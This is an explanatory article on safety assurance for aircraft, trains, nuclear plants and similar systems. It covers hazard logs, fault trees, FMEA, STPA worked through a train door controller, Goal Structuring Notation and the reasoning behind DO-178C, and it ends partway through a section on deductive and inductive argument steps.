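# Hazard analysis and structured argument in safety assurance

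## What safety assurance must establish

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers do this work for aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and medical devices. It informs the decision about whether anyone may use the system, and under what conditions. When a public authority makes that decision, the process is usually called certification, or licensing in the nuclear industry. According to *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), certification usually depends on whether a system reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level, but authorities differ a great deal in how they judge this and what evidence they ask for. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of the safety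 case, which is one way of making that judgement.

The authority has to decide whether an aircraft type is safe before it can count accidents. Under US rules for commercial aircraft, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of all aircraft of the type. Official guidance gives about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as an aid to judgement. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) writes that a type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while the flight tests before certification might amount to 10³.

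A thousand clean test flights reveal very little about a rare fault. Suppose a design has a flaw that brings down one flight in a million. The chance that it gets through 1,000 test flights without an accident is about 99.9%. The chance that it gets through 10 million flights in service is about one in 22,000. Rushby writes the probability of surviving *n* flights as

P(*n*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

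where *p* is the probability, judged in advance, that the system has no fault able to cause such a failure, and *q* is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one flight. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and only *p* remains. Confidence in a long service life therefore rests on *p*, and *p* has to come mainly from examining the design and the way its makers built it.

Service experience helps only slowly, so the first passengers still depend heavily on a judgement made before they boarded. Rushby cites a statistical result by Strigini and Povyakalo that, with *p* above 0.9, even a worst-case prediction stays well above that floor, provided the failure-free flights already made exceed a tenth of the total in question. On that rule, a thousand test flights would support a prediction over somewhat less than 10,000 flights, test flights included. That is enough for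 a first period with a small fleet, and the flights accumulated by then support a prediction over a longer period.

### Losses, hazards and controls

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury or environmental damage. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that, in a worst-case environment, leads to a loss. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) uses a chemical plant to explain why engineers need both terms. People are harmed only if the plant releases a toxic chemical while they are nearby and the weather carries it towards them instead of dispersing it. The plant's designer controls only the release, so the release is the hazard, and the designer must address it regardless of the weather.

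Controls are the measures that deal with hazards, and Leveson ranks them. The best is a design that cannot enter the hazardous state, followed by one that makes the state less likely, then one that detects the state and brings the system out of it. Measures that only limit the damage, such as alarms and escape routes, rank last. A control can also introduce hazards of its own. For example, an automatic subsystem can detect and suppress fire in an airliner's cargo hold, but *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that engineers then have to consider what could stop the subsystem from working and what new dangers it adds to the aircraft.

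Safety is different from reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Keyless cars illustrate the difference. The driver stops the engine with a button, and some drivers, used to thinking that a car is off if they have the key with them, get out while the engine is still running. If the car is in a garage, the exhaust can fill the house with carbon monoxide. The US government keeps no count of the deaths, but Fortune (2018) cited a newspaper's count of 28 since 2006. Such deaths can happen without any fault in the car, because the engine is designed to keep running until someone switches it off.

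The older design nearly ruled out the hazard, because a driver had to turn the engine off to remove the key. Some manufacturers have since added more insistent alerts, which work only if the driver notices and responds. Others shut the engine off automatically. The New York Times (2019) reported that Ford's version does so after the engine has idled for half an hour with the key fob outside the car, and General Motors paid $5 per car to install a shut-off in a 2015 recall. A car that stops its own engine is safer than one that keeps running but, in a narrow sense, less reliable. Leveson (2013) observes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that safety and reliability can conflict in this way in many systems. She adds that it makes no sense to call a single valve safe without knowing what surrounds it.

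The remaining terms are used to answer questions such as whether thirty minutes is short enough. A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false, such as "The shut-off keeps carbon monoxide in the house below a harmful level." Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, analyses, operating records or, in this case, gas measurements from closed garages. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to include reasons to believe that the test garages resemble the ones people own. A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Structured" means that the main claim is supported by lower claims, and those by still lower ones, until each branch ends in evidence. An assurance case has the same form but can concern any critical property,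 such as security.

### The search that cannot be complete

Ford's shut-off, as the newspaper described it, works only if the fob is outside the car. It doesn't protect a driver who leaves the fob in the cup holder and walks indoors. This case is easy to think of once someone has pointed it out, but a real system has many others that nobody has noticed yet.

Full assurance would require engineers to think of every circumstance a system will meet and everything that could go wrong in each. Both sets may be infinite, but engineers have limited time and money. Rushby (2015) therefore concludes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that assurance can supply highly credible reasons for believing a system will do no harm, but never a guarantee. Leveson agrees, though she disagrees with defenders of safety cases on much else. She writes that in forty years she has never met a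 safety engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen. Complex systems now have too many possible states for anyone to test them all before use, and engineers call what turns up later "unknown unknowns".

A method of assurance must therefore include a reason to think that its search for hazards was good enough. For a long time that reason was experience. Engineers investigated accidents, wrote the lessons into codes of practice, and treated compliance with the code as assurance. This can work well in settled technologies. British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade from 1866 to 317 in the decade from 1886, and deaths from 636 to 185, while working pressures rose steeply. Contemporaries credited better design, better operation and improvements such as drilled rivet holes. But codes are based on how earlier machines failed, so they may not cover the ways a new kind of machine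 can fail.

For novel systems, assurance has to rely more on hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards and how they can arise. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, expects operators to identify hazards "by a thorough and systematic process". Rushby goes further, requiring assurance to establish that the analysis was complete and effective and that the later design deals with every hazard the analysts found. Someone still has to show, for each particular plant or aircraft, that the analysis was in fact thorough and complete.

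### Two traditions

System safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards and eliminating or controlling them throughout a system's life, grew out of American military losses after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. The prevailing method, nicknamed "fly-fix-fly", was to investigate each crash, remove its cause and resume flying. Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but many aeronautical engineers doubted that pilots were responsible for so many, and argued that safety had to be designed into an aircraft, just as performance and structural strength were.

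The first intercontinental missiles strengthened their case, because these had no pilots whose errors could explain the explosions. Leveson recounts that on the Atlas and Titan programmes of the 1950s, each designer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem but nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole, so problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within eighteen months of the missiles entering service. Fixing the design would have cost so much that the government retired the weapon after less than two years, instead of the planned minimum of ten, and rushed its successor, Minuteman, into service.

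Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract. For projects that complex, engineers developed techniques such as the fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. From 1966 the Department of Defense required a system safety programme in every development or modification contract. The first edition of its standard for this work, MIL-STD-882, dates from July 1969 and was replaced by *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). NASA built a similar programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Leveson's hazard analysis method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), continues this work and covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

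The British tradition began with nuclear licensing. After the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, the industry started to write safety cases for its designs, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Rushby describes these as essentially narratives that explained a design and the reasons behind it. The idea spread to other industries after 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them. The committee wanted regulations to set goals and leave the methods to industry. It also wanted controls to be proportionate to the risk and to allow for cost. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 put much of this into law. That same year, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a later release of dioxin at Seveso, in Italy, the European Community began to require safety reports from hazardous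 sites.

Offshore oil kept its older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that operators produce safety cases and that some fixed rules remain. Wilkinson, a former offshore regulator, stresses in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen asked for both, and argues that rules alone could never have kept pace with changes in the technology.

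Computers had meanwhile exposed a weakness in the narrative style. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for more functions, including emergency shutdown, and the engineers preparing the safety case found that they had no good way to fit a computer system into it. They therefore demanded an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. These arguments were still in prose, and reviewers struggled with them. In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. The graphical notations of the 1990s were a response to this problem. The most common today is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams claims, reasoning and evidence.

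American system safety thus developed through contracts between a military buyer and its designers, while the British safety case developed through an operator's submissions to a regulator. In practice the two overlap. A British nuclear safety case must identify hazards systematically, and an American system safety programme must record each hazard and how the engineers resolved it.

### The dispute

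Leveson and other critics of safety cases hold that the decision to use a dangerous system should be based on systematic hazard analysis and on controls that engineers build in from the start, because a capable writer can argue persuasively that an unsafe system is safe. Defenders reply that somebody still has to explain why the hazards found are the right ones and why the controls are sufficient.

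The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "safety case". Leveson uses "assurance case" as the general term and restricts "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation uses "safety case" for all the documents an operator uses to demonstrate safety, including its account of hazards, possible faults and operating limits. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says a good safety case should examine why a system may be unsafe, which Leveson's definition does not require. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, recalls that the review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". An objection to safety cases in Leveson's sense may therefore not apply to everything a British regulator would call a safety case.

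## How hazard analysis works

A train door has to stay locked while the train is moving, and it has to open when passengers need to get out. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, used a simplified controller for such a door as their example. It opens the door when a passenger or the conductor asks, and closes it when the conductor asks, but only in appropriate situations. Their safety requirements include these four:

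- The door stays locked while the train is moving.
- The train cannot move while the door is unlocked.
- The door does not harm anyone standing in the doorway.
- People can open the door by hand in an emergency, once the train has stopped.

These requirements can conflict. A lock that nobody can force protects passengers on a moving train, but it could kill them if the train has stopped and is on fire. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such conflicts before they build the door.

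### From finding a hazard to closing it

American military contractors follow the process in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), this is still the current revision of the 1969 standard and has had one set of changes, in September 2023. Those changes concern harm to civilians in military operations. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and had not yet decided whether to revise it or adopt a non-government standard.

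Hazard analysis begins with a plan and a systematic search, which must cover the system's hardware, software, users and environment, and its whole life up to disposal. Engineers record each hazard in a hazard log, along with its causes, its controls and whether it is closed. One entry for the train might begin "train moves with a door open". As the work goes on, engineers add the accident that could follow, the controls they considered, the ones they chose, the evidence that these work and the decision to accept any remaining risk.

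They then rank the hazard by severity and probability. Severity has four levels, and anything that could cause a death is "catastrophic". Probability has six, from "frequent" down to "improbable" and "eliminated". A matrix converts each pair into a high, serious, medium or low risk. The open door is catastrophic because somebody could fall from a moving train and die. A catastrophic hazard is at least a medium risk, even if it is improbable, unless it is eliminated. The Department of Defense does not allow warnings, training or protective equipment to count as elimination.

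The standard ranks controls much as Leveson does, but in five steps. The door examples here are illustrations:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. A carriage with one door fewer has one door fewer to leave open.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe. The door could open inwards, so that people leaning on it push it shut. A crowd trying to escape would push it shut too.
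3. Add an engineered feature or device, such as an interlock that cuts power to the wheels unless the sensors show every door locked.
4. Add a warning device, such as a light in the driver's cab.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The conductor could have to look along the train before it departs.

A project moves down the list when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For the two highest severity levels, it should avoid relying on the last group alone. The order is only a preference, because the aim is the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance".

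Someone must then check that the builders installed each control and that it works. For the interlock, an inspector could trace the wiring, and a test crew could hold each door open in turn and try to drive away. Before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, an official with the right level of authority must accept the remaining risk. If that risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

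The engineers can now close the entry, but they may have to reopen it. The log stays in use as long as the system does, and new software, a different kind of user or an accident on a similar train can show that the original assessment was wrong.

### Fault trees and failure modes

To rank the open-door hazard, engineers need to know how it could happen. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from an event to its possible causes. Gleirscher and Carlan applied it to the event "train departs with open doors" and found that two faults together could cause it, one in the optical encoder that tracks the door's position and the other in a set of additional infrared sensors.

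In the diagram, an AND gate joins these two causes because the event needs both. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The smallest combinations of causes that can produce the event are called minimal cut sets, and the faulty encoder and faulty infrared sensors form one of them. Listing the cut sets shows engineers where to act, since preventing any one cause in a set stops that set from producing the event.

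A fault tree also allows a calculation. If A is a fault in the encoder and B a fault in the infrared sensors, the probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B when A has already happened. If the two faults are independent, A makes no difference to B, and P(B | A) is simply P(B). Suppose, with invented figures, that each fault is present at one departure in 100,000. Then

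P(A and B) = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one departure in ten billion. A door that serves 100 departures a day for 27 years will see about a million of them. Assume the worst, that whenever both sensors are faulty the door is open and somebody falls out. The chance of this in the door's lifetime is still only about one in 10,000. In the military standard's terms that is a "remote" probability, and a remote catastrophic hazard is a serious risk.

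Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail, then works out the effects on the system. One failure mode in Gleirscher and Carlan's example is a loss of power to the H-bridge, the circuit that drives the door's motor in either direction. If the door is open at that moment, the motor can't close it, and the train must not leave. If the door is closed and the train has stopped in a fire, the motor can't open it, so the manual release must work without the motor.

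In their other failure mode, the controller calculates the wrong door position. As remedies, they propose sturdier sensors, a function that detects inconsistent data and a wiring check during assembly. Analysts often decide which failure modes to treat first by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

FMEA normally takes one failure at a time. An analyst could judge a faulty encoder tolerable because the infrared sensors would catch the error, judge faulty infrared sensors tolerable because of the encoder, and never consider both failing together. A fault tree shows this combination, but only after someone has thought of the event at the top of the tree. Many projects therefore use both methods, though NASA did not for a long time. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability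 of mission success that the agency turned away from numerical risk analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It took up fault trees after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of one in ten billion depends on independence. But both sets of sensors sit on the same door, where the same ice or brake dust can cover them, and they may share a power supply. Suppose that in one case out of ten, whatever disables the encoder disables the infrared sensors too. Then P(B | A) is 0.1, and

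P(A and B) = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶

This is ten thousand times the earlier result, although each sensor is as reliable as before. Over a million departures, the train would on average leave once with the door open, and the risk would go from serious to high. Gleirscher and Carlan left such common causes out to keep their example simple, and they note that variants of FTA and FMEA can handle them. An analyst who uses those variants still has to notice the shared cause.

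The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner whose battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to direct smoke away from the cabin, but this protection was not independent of the fault, because the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system.

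The calculation also assumes that each cause is a random failure with a rate that somebody can measure. This is reasonable for an encoder. Encoders wear out, and a manufacturer that has sold thousands can count how many fail each year. Software is different. Suppose the door controller's program contains an error, C, that makes it treat an open door as closed. The error is enough to cause the event by itself, so it enters the tree through an OR gate, and for small probabilities the total is roughly

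P(train departs with door open) ≈ P(A and B) + P(C)

If C occurs on just one departure in a million, it matters ten thousand times as much as the two sensor faults did when they were independent. The answer then depends almost entirely on P(C), the number engineers know least about.

A program does not wear out. Given the same inputs in the same state, it produces the same error every time, so the frequency of the error depends on how often those conditions arise in service. If engineers knew the conditions, they would fix the program instead of estimating how often it fails. They can run it through simulated journeys and count the errors, but the result applies to real journeys only as far as the simulation resembles them. Adding a second computer running the same program does not help, because both will produce the error together, so P(B | A), the probability that the second fails given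 that the first has failed, is 1.

Rushby's *p*, the probability that a system has no fault that could cause a disaster, still applies to a program as well as to a valve. But *p* expresses confidence in a design, and nobody can measure it by counting broken units.

The Department of Defense accepts that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". Its standard instead ranks software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. If the door program controls the lock and nothing else could catch its errors in time, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition, they need not analyse the code. A project that skips the work for the most critical software must record the risk as high. This work gives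 engineers better reasons to trust the program, but they still have no failure probability for it to use in the fault tree.

Fault trees can include software errors as events alongside hardware failures and human errors, according to the NASA handbook's definition as reproduced by the training firm PPI. Accidents in which no component fails are harder to handle. The Mars Polar Lander was meant to switch off its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected the ground. As expected, unfolding the legs also produced false signals, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software engineers had the program start early to spread the load on the processor. According to Leveson and Thomas, the program treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify this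 only as the most probable cause.

Leveson and Thomas go too far in concluding that methods which break a system into components cannot identify such causes, since an analyst could write "software shuts engines down early" in a box of a fault tree and look for reasons underneath it. But a search for failed parts would not prompt the analyst to do so, because the sensors and the program both worked as specified and the mistake was in what the engineers had specified.

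### STPA: losses, hazards and control

Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as keeping the system's behaviour within limits. The commands that do this come from controllers, which can be computers, drivers or whole organisations. STPA can start from a rough concept, whereas FTA and FMEA need a fairly detailed design. STPA has four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modelling the control structure, identifying the unsafe control actions and working out the loss scenarios.

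Gleirscher and Carlan drew a control loop for their train door but applied only FTA and FMEA to it. The STPA example below, including the table, is original and based on their requirements.

The loss here is death or injury. "Faulty encoder" is a possible cause and not a hazard, because it describes one component and not the state of the whole system. "Train in motion" doesn't qualify either, because a train that never moves is of no use. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than seven to ten hazards and keeping the word "unsafe" out of them, since the point is to say what unsafe means. Three hazards follow from the door's requirements:

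- *Moving with a door open*: the train moves while a door is open or unlocked.
- *Caught in the door*: a door strikes or traps someone in the doorway.
- *No way out*: people cannot leave through the door of a stopped train in an emergency.

The analyst negates each hazard to get a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. For example, the train must not move while a door is open or unlocked. This constraint covers Gleirscher and Carlan's first two requirements, one of which restricts the door and the other the train.

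The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In this case, the passengers and the conductor send requests to the door controller. The controller sends commands to the motor and the lock, and it also signals to the driver's controls whether the train may depart. The encoder and infrared sensors send back the door's position, and a speed sensor shows whether the wheels are turning. An arrow means only that a command or signal can pass, not that the command is correct, that it arrives or that anyone obeys it.

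Analysts also write down the information each controller needs, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. The door controller needs information about whether the train is moving so that it can keep the door locked during travel, and about whether the door is locked so that it can allow a departure. Working through these duties can reveal a missing signal before anyone has chosen a sensor. For example, the controller can't carry out a duty to open the door in an emergency if it receives no signal that there is an emergency.

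### The command to open the doors

In the third step, analysts ask when each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. They consider four possibilities: the controller may fail to give the command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Duration matters only for a command that continues, so the table assumes that the motor moves the door only while the controller gives the "open doors" command.

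*Unsafe control actions for "open doors" (original illustration)*

| Kind | When it is unsafe | Hazard | Safety constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The train has stopped in an emergency and someone asks for the door to open | No way out | Open the door on request when the train has stopped in an emergency |
| Given | The train is travelling between stations | Moving with a door open | Do not open the door between stations while the train is moving |
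| Given | The train has stopped with no platform outside the door, and there is no emergency | None listed yet | Do not open the door without a platform outside, except in an emergency |
| Too early | The train is braking for a station but has not stopped | Moving with a door open | Wait until the train has stopped |
| Too late | More than a set number of seconds have passed since an emergency request on a stopped train | No way out | Open the door within that number of seconds |
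| Wrong order | The controller has already allowed the train to depart | Moving with a door open | Withdraw permission to depart and confirm that the train is held before opening the door |
| Stopped too soon | In an emergency, the gap is still too narrow for a person to get through | No way out | Continue until the door is fully open |
| Applied too long | The conductor has ordered the door closed and the train is about to leave | Moving with a door open | End the command, then confirm that the door is locked, before allowing departure |

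Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. "Open doors" is harmless when a train is stopped at a platform but dangerous when it is moving at full speed. Designers would have left out a command that was always dangerous. The table omits a door failing to open at an ordinary stop because this only delays people, but a railway that counted delay as a loss would include it. The table also omits people being caught in the door, because this results mostly from the command to close, which needs its own table.

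One row has no matching hazard. Suppose a long train stops with its last carriage beyond the end of the platform, and a passenger opens the door in the dark and steps out. The train is not moving, nobody is caught in the door and there is no emergency. None of the four requirements covers this case, though Gleirscher and Carlan offered them only as examples. Leveson and Thomas advise that a dangerous command with no matching hazard is a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete. The analyst should therefore go back and add a fourth hazard: *a door opens onto the track without an emergency*. The control structure must also change, because the controller has no information about where the platform is.

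In STPA, the analyst lists unsafe commands even when a safeguard already exists to guard against them. For example, an interlock may stop the train from moving with a door open, but the analyst still lists every command that would make the interlock necessary. STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work, and designers would not want the controller to give the wrong command even if the safeguard works.

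### How the loss could come about

The last step is to explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. This explanation, called a loss scenario, has to describe a connected sequence of events, because a list of causes such as "sensor fault" and "loss of power" makes it easy to miss how they combine. Here are two scenarios for the door.

*A component fails.* A train has stopped in a tunnel and smoke is entering a carriage. A passenger asks for the door to open, and the controller gives the command at once. But the H-bridge has lost its power supply, so the motor does not turn, the door stays shut, and people cannot get out.

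The controller acted correctly in this scenario. The FMEA included the same failure, but this scenario adds the circumstances that make it deadly. The obvious control is a manual release that works without the motor or its power supply. The release also has to be within reach of somebody who can't see through smoke.

A train door can open while the train is moving even though no component has failed. Suppose a train is approaching a station on rails covered with wet leaves. A passenger has already pressed the door button, and the controller has stored the request. The driver brakes, the wheels lock and the train slides. The speed sensor, which counts wheel turns, correctly measures zero. The designers took zero wheel speed to mean that the train had stopped, so the controller opens the door.

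A fault tree analyst could not assign a failure rate to any part of this story, because every part met its specification. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar accident, in which an aircraft landed on a very wet runway and its wheels slid over the water. The software used wheel speed, among other signals, to decide whether the aircraft was on the ground. The signals did not meet its conditions, so it prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

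The scenario adds a constraint that the door controller must not treat zero wheel speed alone as proof that the train has stopped. Engineers could add a sensor that measures movement over the ground, such as a radar, or make the controller wait until the wheels have been still for several seconds. Waiting is cheaper, but it also delays the door in an emergency, so engineers who choose it have to return to the "too late" row and decide how long people in a burning carriage can wait.

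### What the results leave open

The analysis produces linked records that connect each scenario to an unsafe or ineffective command, each command to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. The constraints become requirements for the designers, and the scenarios become tests. If someone later proposes removing the delay before the door opens, an engineer can trace the delay back to the sliding train and see why it was there. The same entries stay in the hazard log through verification and acceptance.

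The analysis depends on the control structure, which the analysts drew themselves. Leveson and Thomas point out that some mistakes in it do little harm. For example, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will usually come across the same problem again when looking for scenarios. Leaving out a controller is more serious. Maintenance staff can often isolate a faulty door by hand, and if the diagram omits them, nobody will ask what happens when they isolate the wrong one. The diagram also doesn't normally show where things are or how a fire would spread. It could show the encoder and the infrared sensors as separate sources of information even though their cables run through the same duct.

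The search for scenarios has no natural end either. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", and it is hard to think of a fifth, but the proof covers only the kinds, and analysts still have to think of the circumstances. The illustration includes wet leaves because trains are known to slide on them. Leveson and Thomas's list of reasons why an aircraft's brake controller might not receive a touchdown signal includes wet runways, crosswinds and failed switches, and ends with "Etc." They also report that STPA has found more causes than older methods in every comparison, but it may still miss some.

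The records also do not show that the controls are sufficient. A test can confirm that the controller waits three seconds, but someone must judge whether three seconds is long enough for a sliding train and short enough for a burning one. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Its hazard log must record that acceptance and the verification behind it, but need not record why the authority thought that the analysts had found the right hazards or that the controls were enough.

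## How a safety argument is built from hazard analysis

Defenders of safety cases want an argument to supply the reasons that the hazard log leaves out. Kelly (2003) presents their position in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, writing that a safety case needs both supporting evidence and an argument that explains it.

Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, reviewed a number of safety cases and talked to people who approve them. He reports that authors often supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees or FMEA tables but did little to explain how these showed that the system met its safety objectives, so readers had to guess. He writes that a company could therefore have a document called a safety case without having a compelling argument that its system was safe.

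*Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, gives a small example of what the explanation adds. A system has two redundant channels, and the argument is that two are sufficient if they fail independently. The evidence consists of hardware failure rates and an analysis of faults that could disable both channels at once. Someone who saw only the failure rates would not know that the whole case depends on independence, as it did for the two sets of sensors on the train door.

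Wilson and colleagues also noticed that the missing reasons were often known only to a few key engineers. In their experience, skilled engineers usually produced cases that were sound "if not obviously compelling", but when something later changed, nobody could easily tell which conclusions it affected.

An argument can also come too late to influence the design. Kelly retells what happened with the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. Engineers designed the plant more or less independently of its safety case, then passed the design to the safety department, which found significant hazards. The engineers redesigned the plant at great expense, and the safety staff found other serious problems. Only the third redesign was acceptable, and for that one the engineers treated the safety case as part of the design requirements. This is good evidence for starting safety work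 early, but weaker evidence for arguments in particular, because an early hazard analysis might have revealed the same problems.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six main elements, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and a reference to evidence is called a "solution".

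*The elements of GSN, with original examples*

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Train door example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The door stays locked while the train is moving |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower claims support the upper one | Consider each unsafe command in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Results of braking tests on wet rails |
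| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information needed to interpret a claim or strategy | The table of unsafe commands |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Drivers obey the departure signal |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a claim or strategy is acceptable | The railway's safety standard recommends this approach |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not developed it yet. The lines must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

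Kelly's doctoral thesis of 1998 set out six steps for building such a diagram from the top down. SCSC illustrates them with a factory press:

1. State the claim. The author writes "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant".
2. Define its terms. The author attaches documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant. The meaning of "acceptably safe" has to come from the argument below.
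3. Choose a strategy. Here there are two: to address every identified operating hazard, and to show compliance with every applicable standard and regulation.
4. Define what the strategy depends on. The author attaches the list of hazards and the list of standards, along with any assumptions, and justifies the strategy if readers might question it.
5. Carry out the strategy. This produces one claim for each hazard and one for each standard. For example, the author now has to show that the design sufficiently mitigates the danger of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. Each new claim goes back to step 1.
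6. Cite the evidence. The author stops when a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly. An inspection report supports the claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts. The claim that the press stops if someone tampers with the cage needs more explanation first.

When the evidence does not fully support a claim, SCSC tells authors to weaken the claim and then work back up the diagram, rechecking every claim that relied on it. For example, if the inspector had looked at the cage around the motor but not the belts, the author could claim only that the motor was enclosed. The claim about trapped hands would no longer follow, and the claim that the press is acceptably safe might not either.

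A team that already has test reports can build the argument from the bottom up by asking what claim each report supports. SCSC recommends this approach only to experienced authors. It also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

### The argument hidden in DO-178C

Engineers can use the same ideas to examine a procedure whose authors never wrote down their reasoning. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical programs but no explanation of why meeting them is enough. Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind section 6.3.1, which covers reviews of the software's high-level requirements.

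Aircraft designers first write system requirements, which define what the aircraft needs from the software. Software engineers turn these into high-level requirements, the first and most general specification of the program. The reviews should establish that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Rushby divided this claim into two parts: the engineers specified everything in the system requirements correctly, and they added nothing that the system requirements do not call for. In the train example, the engineers might omit the rule that the door must not open until the train stops, or they might add a function that opens every door automatically at the end of the line.

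Section 6.3.1 has seven objectives, and two of them match the two parts of the claim. One is that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and the other is that reviewers can trace them to the system requirements. The remaining five are that the high-level requirements:

- are accurate and consistent;
- are verifiable;
- use accurate algorithms;
- conform to the project's standards;
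- are compatible with the computer that will run the program.

In Rushby's first reconstruction, these five mostly give reviewers more confidence in the other two. For example, reviewers cannot reliably judge whether requirements comply with anything if the requirements contradict each other. Compatibility with the computer depends partly on whether the required timing is realistic. Rushby once worked on a change to the software that chose which jets would turn the Space Shuttle. Many months into the work, the team found that the shuttle's old computers could not run the specified calculation in the few milliseconds available.

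Writing out the argument exposed an ambiguity in the traceability objective. Its title suggests that reviewers should trace each high-level requirement back to a system requirement, which would reveal unwanted additions. But according to its text, they should ensure that the system requirements "were developed into" high-level requirements, which would reveal omissions. If reviewers follow the text, the argument has no support for the claim that the software engineers added nothing.

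Rushby offers several versions of the argument and has no strong opinion about which is closest to what the committee intended. The exercise does not show that DO-178C is unsafe. In 2015, he knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements, which other guidelines cover. Engineers in a field with long experience can evidently do without an explicit argument. They have more need of one when they want to replace an activity with a new technique, because they must then know what the old activity was for.

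### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if the upper claim must be true whenever the lower claims are. For example:

- The carriage has two doors.
- The left door is locked.
- The right door is locked.
- Therefore every door in the carriage is locked.

Without the first line the conclusion would not follow, because there might be a third door. Rushby writes the general form as

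p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

where *c* is the upper claim and each *p* is a lower claim or an item of evidence.

An inductive step strongly supports a claim but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose engineers make a train slide on wet rails 300 times, and each time the door stays shut until the train stops. If the controller opened the door too early on one slide in 100, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The tests are therefore good evidence against a fault that common, but they could easily miss a much rarer one.

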